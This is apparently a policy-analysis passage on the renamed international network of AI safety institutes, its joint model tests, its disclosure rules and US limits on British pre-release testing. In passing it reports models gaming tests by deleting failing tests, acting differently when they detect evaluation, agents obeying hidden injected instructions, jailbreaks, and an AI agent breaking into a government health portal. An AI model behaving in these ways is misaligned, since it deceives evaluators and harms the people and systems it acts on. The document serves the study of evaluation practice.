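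In December the members chose a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft announcement that described the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The published version, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also uses "re-focus" and adds that the science of evaluation must keep pace with the technology. Kim similarly attributed the change to how rapidly AI had changed since the Network's founding, but *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) also reports that the new name followed British-led calls to drop the old label.

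None of these explanations accounts for the loss of the word "safety", since the members had already made testing one of their four priorities in 2024 under the old title. The negotiation explains it better. Two members wanted "safety" removed, three had resisted the proposed replacements, and all five could accept "measurement" without appearing at home to have lost. This is an inference from the sequence of events, as no participant has publicly described the bargaining.

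Britain took over the leadership as Network Coordinator rather than chair. Its institute was the obvious candidate on capacity alone, with about 200 staff by J-AISI's count in March 2026, against roughly 60 each at CAISI and the EU's AI Office and 30 in Japan. A coordinator with staff to spare gives the Network part of what The Future Society, in its essay, had wanted from a secretariat, but the Network depends on one government to provide it.

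### Four texts compared

The members' published language changed more than their membership did.

| Text | Stated purpose | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement, November 2024 | Advance AI safety, understand risks and minimise harm | "Potential global risks", none specified |
| British announcement, December 2025 | Keep the science of evaluation up with the technology; build trust | None |
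| Consensus and open questions, February 2026 | Build trust and support confident adoption | Real-world harm and "concerning capabilities", both only under open questions |
| Best-practice guidance, July 2026 | Build trust and support confident adoption | Cyber misuse, as an example of something to test for |

The 2024 statement described adoption as a benefit that safety work would make possible. By December 2025, British officials were presenting public trust as the way to achieve innovation, jobs and business growth. The members' promise to include countries at all levels of development was no longer a priority. They kept part of it in the February text, agreeing that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The July guidance has no section on the subject.

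The members' position changed most clearly on risk assessment. In 2024 they said they would establish a shared scientific basis for it. In February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they listed as unresolved whether evaluators should use "risk models" at all, meaning theories of how a measured capability could lead to harm. Evaluators can assess risk informally without a written model. But a measurement is little use for judging danger without some account of how harm could follow, and the members could no longer agree that one was needed.

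The decline is easy to exaggerate, because the 2024 mission statement was also vague about dangers, and the first joint test covered academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages, none of which is a catastrophic risk. Synthetic content was the Network's most definite early subject. In Vancouver, Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on it, but it does not appear in either of the Network's joint texts of 2026. Security framing is a poor explanation for that loss, because the British institute kept fraud and child sexual abuse among its subjects when it took its new name. A network organised around British "security" priorities would therefore have had good reason to continue work on synthetic content.

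### What the Network has published since

The February 2026 text contains eight points of agreement and five open questions. Most of the points concern good scientific practice: evaluators should state their objectives, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the quality of the results, report uncertainty and make the main findings understandable to policymakers. These practices are uncontroversial, but outsiders need them to compare results from different institutes.

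Besides risk models, members had not agreed on what to prioritise with limited money, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it, or what information to share. Several institutes addressed these questions in separate papers. The French institute advised starting from the decision an evaluation is meant to inform, and the Singaporean one discussed testing complete systems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues for reporting as much as possible, subject to selective disclosure. It also lists the EU AI Office as a contributor to the series. Of the four contributors it names, only Canada belongs to the Five Eyes.

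The main product so far of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators, the organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated evaluation, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Much of the advice is about capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a test shows what a model can do. A poor prompt makes a model look weaker than it is, but repeatedly adjusting the prompt on the same questions makes the score too high.

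To fix this, the guide recommends splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour with two to five questions, tunes the prompts on 70–80% of them, and holds back 20–30% for the final score. With a 200-question test, that might mean 5 questions for exploring, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The percentages are a starting point and can change as long as each set is large enough. The guide also recommends checking automated grades against human judgement and recording whether the model's safeguards were on or off during the test.

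The guide also covers two important safety problems, although it treats them as sources of measurement error. Models may find loopholes that earn a high score without solving the task, such as deleting a test that their code fails. They may also behave differently when the input suggests they are being evaluated, and a model may detect this without mentioning it. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI study both behaviours, and an evaluator who follows the guide would be more likely to catch them.

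The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) does not explain how to build new evaluations or interpret results, according to its summary. It also leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), tests of AI agents, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. Governments need such methods to judge whether a model would help a novice make a weapon or would act against its operators' wishes. The Network's members point to guidance from other bodies for some of the omitted areas and say that the Network may cover these areas later, with agents next on its list.

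### The American draft behind the guidance

The members present their guide as a complement to existing advice, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on automated benchmark evaluations, but the guide also relies on that draft. Its three principles for designing a test (comparable results, realistic conditions and controlled cost) follow the American document, and it refers readers there for detail on choosing tests, adjusting prompts and writing code. The members also drew on a British protocol for elicitation and a Singaporean guide to testing applications, and they cite a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing test records. CAISI thus had a large influence on the text, whether or not its staff travelled to Seoul.

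American officials described this influence in terms of rivalry. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The British institute published the consensus itself without mentioning adversaries. Governments can evidently agree on a technical text while giving their own publics quite different reasons for signing it, which supports the sceptics who think that labels matter less than interests.

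### A neutral refuge, or a network without its subject?

Measurement science may have given the Americans a reason to stay in the network. The Trump administration disliked the word "safety" but was comfortable with "measurement". In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and universities and announced an expansion of its work on AI measurement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. A CAISI official could defend membership of a measurement network to political superiors more easily than membership of a safety network.

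Dropping "safety" from the Network's name was not a condition of American attendance. The Americans attended the Vancouver meeting under the old name, and the San Diego meeting was already planned by October, two months before the members agreed on the new name. The new name may have made it easier for CAISI to put its work into joint publications, but this is harder to check because both of the Network's joint texts on evaluation practice came out after the change.

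The other reading, that the Network survived by giving up its subject, fits the published texts better. All the members stayed, but they stopped saying what they were worried about. They chose a narrower programme than the word "measurement" in their new name required. NIST's renamed consortium has task groups on risks and impacts, on bias, and on chemical and biological security, so even an American agency under the same political pressure could measure dangerous things under a neutral title.

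The choice may have a more ordinary explanation. The February text mentions a tension between openness about methods and the danger of helping others reproduce "concerning capabilities", a tension that it says matters less for harmless capabilities. Ten governments of very different capacity that publish everything they agree on will find it easiest to agree on harmless tests. As models become more dangerous, the sensitive tests become harder to discuss in such a group, whatever its name. This explanation doesn't depend on security framing, although security bodies with their own secrecy rules would probably make the difficulty worse.

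Despite these pressures, no member has left the Network since its launch, and none has joined. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking it to the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all regions. Such a link could broaden participation without admitting new members, but it would bring the Network closer to governments that Washington says it wants to counter.

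The published work does not show the split in sharing that critics of security framing would predict. Anyone can read the guidance, including scientists in countries outside the Network, and members beyond the Five Eyes wrote a good part of the related papers. The sharing is limited in content. In 2024 the members wrote of sharing results from their own national evaluations, but the 2026 texts are about methods. The agenda has clearly narrowed, but towards ordinary capability tests rather than towards weapons and cyber-attacks, as the argument for cooperative framing would predict.

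There appears to have been no full meeting since Seoul, and no member has announced that it is leaving. Some cooperation is now bilateral. The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed an agreement on AI safety in July 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*). On 8 and 9 October the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The South Korean institute presented its work on red-teaming models that handle images as well as text, which the Network's guide does not cover. All three institutes still have "safety" in their names. One agreement and one workshop are thin evidence of a trend, and J-AISI had already noted in March that members were exploring bilateral technical work. Still, the agreement and workshop suggest that at least some members want to cooperate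 more closely than the Network currently does.

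## Joint testing by several institutes

The members of the Network tested models together three times before they wrote guidance on testing, and published the results in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In a joint test, several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compare the results. Joint testing takes more openness than agreeing on a text, because each institute has to show the others its code, its settings and sometimes its mistakes.

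### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first round in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests whether a model invents answers to questions that a text does not answer, and MMMLU compares performance in 14 languages. The institutes wanted to study how to test together rather than to discover anything new about Llama, so they accepted that the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

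On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the same model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples, but the American institute measured an accuracy of 96.4% (±0.5) and the Singaporean institute 89.9%.

To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and records of the model's output, and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and to parsing, the rule by which software picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the limit is too low, a model that reasons at length can run out of space before it reaches its answer, and a strict parser can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. The software marks the response wrong in both cases. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, within the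 American margin of error.

Apparent errors therefore fell from 101 to 38 per 1,000 problems, so more than 60% of the mistakes first attributed to the model came from the test. The institutes did not publish how much each setting contributed. The British score, 94.8% (±0.6), remained slightly lower, perhaps because the British team used different worked examples.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 came from differences in prompting, not from a fault. The British institute gave basic instructions with no examples and measured a score of 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean institute added four examples and measured 77.5. The American institute wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and measured 82.7. The British score is a better guide to how the model handles a plain question, while the American score is a better guide to what it can do with help. In its 2026 guide, the International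 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows such differences in prompting where the purpose of a test calls for them, but tells evaluators always to score outputs in the same way.

The American institute ran the language test alone. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer, and the second round relied on native speakers.

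### Harmful requests in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second round of joint testing, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The members presented it at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu.

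The full set contained 699 prompts per language, though the tests in some languages used only part of it. The prompts asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement, or tried to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safety rules). The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests, and native speakers at the other institutes judged the replies.

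These raters found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. A third model that graded the same replies disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of the Japanese ones and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the grading model accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

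Some differences came from national law rather than from the model or the software. The Canadian institute, which judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright infringement, because Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired in 2016. Two institutes applying different laws could therefore correctly reach different verdicts on the same reply.

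### Agents, fraud and hacking

The members published the third round on 17 July 2025 to accompany their Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It tested AI agents, which plan actions and use software tools to carry them out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cyber-attacks.

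Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for help with fraud, and others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read. A third kind was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contained a password. The larger agent handled 46% of the tasks safely on average, and the smaller one 23%. Both rates were far below those in the second round, but the models and subjects differed, and the institutes ran each test only once.

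The agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often to operate the translated tools. The Canadian team suspected that the agents looked safer in Farsi partly because they were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

Britain led the cyber strand. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. Seventy-nine came from the Intercode benchmark and 40 from Cybench, a much harder set of professional-level puzzles. In one set of baseline runs, the better model succeeded in about 68% of Intercode attempts but about 10% of Cybench attempts.

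The institutes gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle and then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39% but had little effect on Model F. The report's final recommendations and the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* both mistakenly swap the two models when describing this result, but the advice to tune temperature separately for each model still holds.

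As in 2024, faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One puzzle referred to a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A stronger model might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

### Did the renamings change the tests?

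| Round | Led by | American role | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint lead | One open-weight | Mathematics, reading, 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | None listed | Two open-weight | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain, one strand each | None listed, but testers used American code | Fraud and leaks: one open-weight, one closed. Cyber: two open-weight | Fraud and leaks in nine languages, cyber-attacks |

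The joint tests continued after Britain and America renamed their institutes. The largest round came after both renamings, and the British institute led half of it five months after taking its new name. The tests shifted towards fraud and cyber-attacks, which were on Britain's new list of priorities. But the second round had already covered crime, and agents that can send emails and move money make fraud an obvious subject for testing.

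The clearest loss was American participation. The United States had led the first round and planned it as a pilot for a broader exercise before the Paris summit. The other nine members took part in that exercise and the next, but the reports do not list the United States in either. It was absent by 10 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump's inauguration and almost four months before his administration renamed the American institute. The change of government therefore explains the absence better than the new name does, although the reports give no reason. The withdrawal was incomplete. Testers in the cyber strand used a version of Cybench that the American centre, CAISI, had published, and American officials attended the Vancouver meeting, though they did not join the test. Kenya missed the meeting but contributed ten fraud tasks.

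The Network ran three rounds of joint testing in nine months but does not appear to have run a fourth. UK AISI announced no new test in its account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The gap could be a delayed effect of security framing, or it could result from the members' decision to spend their time writing guidance. The published record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

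The South Korean and Singaporean institutes did continue on their own with a two-country test, and announced the results in January 2026 in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The paper describes 12 routine tasks, including employee onboarding, and five kinds of leak, such as sending internal information to outsiders. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Both institutes still have "safety" in their names, which slightly supports the view that cooperative language helps. But the two had also worked on leaks in the third round, and two institutes can organise a test more easily than ten.

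None of the rounds required anyone to share a secret model. Most of the models were open-weight, and nothing in the third report suggests that the institutes had special access to the closed ones they used. The institutes became less open about which models they had tested. In 2024 they published Llama's scores under its name. In the second round they named both models but did not say which earned which score, and in the third they named none. They may have wanted to avoid embarrassing companies whose cooperation they need, or to keep attention on the methods.

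### Selective disclosure

The Network has never published a joint test of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its one test of cyber capabilities used public puzzles and models that anyone could download. This restraint began before the renamings. The taskforce for testing national security risks, which NIST announced on the same day as the first joint test, consisted only of American agencies. The United States was already sharing less sensitive tests and keeping the sensitive ones to itself while its government still spoke of AI safety.

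The Canadian institute tries to turn this habit into a rule, with openness as the default, in a paper on disclosure that ISED published in July 2026. Under this rule, evaluators should always explain a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. They should withhold question sets with dangerous contents, techniques for defeating safeguards, and enough of any test to stop developers from training on it. The last restriction applies even to a school mathematics test, because a model that has already seen the answers will score too high.

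Evaluators who withhold a biological test can still describe how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. The Canadians also distinguish three audiences. The public receives what is safe, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under controls, and developers may need full details to repair their models. The paper lists the Network's members among the bodies that could receive jailbreak methods. The Network is a wider group than the Five Eyes, but the published rounds show no exchange of this kind. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly recommended that the two institutes share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

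AI companies use similar tiers for biological tests but restrict findings by default. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, drawn from discussions among its member firms, sorts findings into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those kept within the company. Findings go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing them will do no harm.

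### Why the dangerous tests are the hardest to share

The first round shows how selective disclosure can mislead. If the three institutes had exchanged only their scores, Singapore's 89.9% would have looked like a genuine result. The error made the model look weak at mathematics, and in a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, the same error would make it look safer than it is. The institutes found the cause by reading one another's code and transcripts, but the transcripts of a biological test could contain instructions that evaluators must withhold.

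Two other features of the joint rounds would be hard to carry over, even if every institute still had "safety" in its name. Human raters in each country caught what the automatic grader missed, so a biological test in ten languages would need vetted translators and specialists in every participating country. Evaluators also have to get past a model's refusals to find out what it can do, and a record of how they did so would help attackers do the same.

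Classification rules can worsen these difficulties, but secure channels and vetted staff can ease them for close allies such as the United States and Britain, whose institutes have tested unreleased models together. Secrecy also causes problems at home. The Cato Institute (2026), an American libertarian think tank, accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but warns that when the government approves a model on the basis of secret tests, people cannot tell whether the reason was safety or political favour.

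Institutes could reduce the risk of false reassurance by first aligning their settings on a harmless public test, then running their own secret questions under the same settings. They would exchange only the scores and a description of the questions. This procedure would probably have caught Singapore's token limit, but it would not reveal a mistake in the secret questions, such as the missing file in the 2025 puzzle.

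## Cooperation among close allies: British testing of American models and the UK–Canada partnership

None of the Network's joint tests required a developer to hand over a secret model. That kind of exchange has taken place mainly between Britain and the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable systems. If security framing helps trusted partners cooperate, as its supporters claim, the benefit should be clearest between these two Five Eyes countries.

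### How Britain came to test American models

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests for advanced AI models together. That November their institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Both developers gave the testers access before release. The teams examined what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development. Officials later classed these subjects as "security", but both institutes still had "safety" in their names at the time, so the two countries' closest technical cooperation began under the older safety framing.

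Cooperation between the British and American institutes also survived their renaming, at least on paper. In the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, a memorandum covering several technologies, the two governments promised a partnership between the institutes on measurement, standards and the study of the most capable models.

Britain got access to the models through AISI's own voluntary arrangements with the developers, not through these agreements between governments. This worked well while the US government took little interest in what American companies showed to foreign testers.

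### An order that made no exception for allies

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to the company's summary of the order quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

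Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the public version with full safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of them lifted and went to a smaller group. Anthropic switched off both for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, and left older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 available. Mondaq describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls covered the chips and tools needed to build AI.

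The government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was a jailbreak that could get Fable 5 to help find weaknesses in software. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* also reports that Anthropic had earlier refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Some of the June order's severity may therefore have had more to do with this dispute than with concern about foreign access.

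Even so, the terms are a pure example of security framing, because they sorted people by nationality. As Anthropic described them, they contained no exception for allies, so a British government scientist was in the same position as any other foreigner. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the priority given to national security and included "international partners and allies" among those it protected, although the order kept the models from those allies' citizens.

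In July the White House also tightened control over access within the United States. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most powerful models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Because the restriction applied to American firms too, distrust of foreign governments cannot fully explain what happened to Britain in September.

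### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to AISI. The company limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to widen access to domestic and international partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. He added that AISI had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out at about the same time.

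On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

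A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers are "American companies". The official added that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, but Bloomberg's report in Business Standard described the request as a change of policy. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which account is right, because American agencies could have finished testing that model first and still left Britain time to test it before the release.

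A rule that puts American testers first can have the same result as a ban, because developers have only a short time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the American review takes up all of that time, British testers get the model only after customers do. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. British scientists can test a model after its launch and publish what they find, but the developer can no longer fix problems before the public uses it. They may also lose the chance to test a version with reduced safeguards.

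### Protectionism, danger or politics?

According to ITPro, the British officials who spoke to the Financial Times about Mythos 5.1 saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. They said this several weeks before the White House request became public. The request suggests that the companies were at least partly following their government, but that is compatible with protectionism. The official's remark about American companies supports the protectionist reading, because it gives a reason based on who owns the models, which would apply equally to a harmless model.

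The security reason also makes practical sense, because the government that first sees a model good at finding software weaknesses can repair its own systems before others have the model. CNA reported the request alongside a series of incidents in which AI systems had broken into real computers. The day before, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal in June. Some of the incidents began during tests, so each additional tester arguably adds a risk. But better containment in every laboratory would reduce that risk, while letting the Americans test first would only postpone it.

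Politics may have contributed too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI and calling for a single set of global principles and standards. President Trump, whom he met on 22 September, dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". No report links the request to this disagreement, and the request may predate the meeting.

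The renamings explain very little of this. AISI had had "Security" in its name for 19 months when the request became public, but neither the name nor the institute's defence links exempted it from the American queue. The new name cannot have caused the loss either, since the institute had tested several generations of American models under it. The models' growing ability to attack computer systems and the summer's incidents fit the timing much better.

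Britain replied in the language of safety. A spokesperson said that AI risks do not stop at borders and that "no country can tackle them alone", which is close to what governments had said at Bletchley. The British government was defending an institute named for security, but it appealed to shared hazards because a national security argument would have supported Washington's right to go first.

Military cooperation was meanwhile growing. On 23 September, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) described a new partnership between a British defence ministry taskforce and the US Defense Department's digital and AI office. The two would develop AI and autonomous systems that both armed forces could use, including to protect critical infrastructure. American officials were evidently willing to develop AI with Britain's defence ministry while keeping models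 from its civilian testers.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, allowing developers to give Britain early access again. The Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, treats this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. None of the parties publicly explained the withdrawal.

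Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is limited evidence that access had been restored, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan neither listed all the models nor said that Mythos 5.1 was among them.

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published the date of the White House's request, so either figure could understate how long the policy was in force.

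The reversal lends some support to the case for security framing. The Americans restored access within weeks, which Narayan credited to a long-standing relationship built on trust, and a country without those ties might have waited much longer. But the relationship had not prevented the loss of access, and Narayan declined to promise that the restored access would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome is, he said, according to The Indian Express.

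### Why access without legal powers is fragile

AISI cannot compel a company to show it anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The voluntary arrangement meant the institute could begin work without waiting for Parliament, and companies could be frank with testers who had no power to punish them. But a developer can stop cooperating without breaking any rule, giving notice or explaining why.

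The British institute and the White House also put unequal pressure on the companies. A Greek summary of Politico's report, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, describes the companies as choosing between withholding their models from the institute and displeasing the White House. Refusing AISI might hurt a developer's reputation somewhat, but refusing Washington could do far more damage, as Anthropic had learned in June when it had to withdraw its best models from all its customers. The White House therefore did not need to issue an order in September.

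Informality also makes the loss of access hard to see. The public learned of the American request from a newspaper, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond the one model. Members of Parliament had to rely on a letter from the institute's director.

A British law could require developers to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would guard against a company deciding to stop cooperating, but would offer much less protection against the American government. If Washington used export controls to forbid what British law required, a developer could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. British ministers would then have to choose between enforcing the rule and having the technology. Britain has no major developer of its own whose models it could withhold in return.

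AISI's bargaining power comes mainly from the usefulness of its testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release, and that evaluators in other countries, including the United States, use its testing software. A developer that shuts the institute out loses skilled testers who charge it nothing. This advantage may shrink as American non-profits and other public bodies improve. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to put more effort into work that needs no early access, such as research on how to verify that others are keeping to an agreement about AI. This research would also be easier to share with countries that have no special relationship with Washington.

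### Britain and Canada rewrite their partnership

On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 agreement. The Cabinet Office published the same text as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The original announcement, in the Canadian department's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, described the partnership as one on AI safety rather than AI security.

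| | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety | AI security |
| International setting | Bletchley Declaration, the growing network of institutes, research with the American institute | Five Eyes, Britain's G20 presidency, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| Information | Sharing expertise on testing; "open dialogue across borders" | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
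| Standards | Exchanging information on each country's work | Developing interoperable security standards together |
| Staff | Measures to facilitate exchanges and secondments | "Exploring" staff exchanges |
| Joint tests | Support for existing testing | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Computing power | Sharing it, including Britain's priority access to a national research facility | Not mentioned |

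The new text is stronger on information and standards. It adds a secure channel, and its regular exchanges on frontier capabilities are more definite than a promise to create "pathways" for expertise. Interoperable standards would let each country recognise security practices the other had approved.

In other respects the renewal is weaker than the original. In 2024 ministers said they would put measures in place for secondments, while in 2026 they only undertook to explore staff exchanges. The renewal also no longer lists shared computing power or joint support for the international scientific report on AI safety, an assessment written for governments around the world. The statement is short, so these omissions don't prove that the work has ended, but the two governments did choose to mention other things.

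The change in setting matters more for other countries. In 2024 the two governments presented their partnership as part of a network that other countries were joining, and committed to building that network. In 2026 they mentioned neither the Network nor Bletchley, but they did mention a September meeting of "like-minded ministers" on AI safety, convened by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

Canada changed less than the title suggests. Its institute is still called the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the 2026 text pairs it with Britain's AI Security Institute. In other agreements from the same year, the label also varied with the partner. Australia signed a memorandum with Canada on AI "safety" in March (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). Two months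 later, it described its agreement with Britain as one on AI "safety and security" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). All three pairs of countries made similar promises to exchange information on capabilities and risks and to work together on evaluation methods. The Five Eyes channels are the main novelty in the British-Canadian text, and the British announcement of the Australian agreement does not mention them.

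### Why one channel closed while another deepened

Within about three weeks in the autumn of 2026, American officials cited national security to justify keeping models from an ally, and British and Canadian officials cited it to justify sharing more sensitive information with each other. Neither critics nor defenders of security framing can explain both decisions by the framing alone.

The two arrangements involved sharing different things. An unreleased model is a commercial product and possibly a weapon against computer systems, and the country that holds it could lose its lead by sharing it. A report on what a model can do is worth less to a rival, and Britain and Canada are hardly rivals in frontier AI. In the sharing game described earlier, each gives little weight to the other's gain, so sharing is worthwhile even with modest trust. Washington apparently cared more about being first,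 even with a close ally.

The word "security" also does not specify whose security is meant. The American official spoke of securing American systems, while British and Canadian ministers spoke of strengthening both their societies. A government that counts its allies' safety as part of its own will use the word to justify sharing, where another uses it to justify withholding. On this evidence, officials' view of who is threatened affects cooperation, rather than the security label itself.

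The two channels are also connected, because Britain can tell Canada what it has learned from American models only if it has had access to them. The terms on which developers share their models may also limit what Britain can pass on. The Five Eyes channels are exposed to American pressure too, since the United States is a member. If Washington restricts access again, the partnership will keep its procedures but have less information to share. Britain also had reasons other than the dispute to look for partners. In April, months before the dispute, Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as the "middle powers" with which Britain would work on AI security, according to Reuters.

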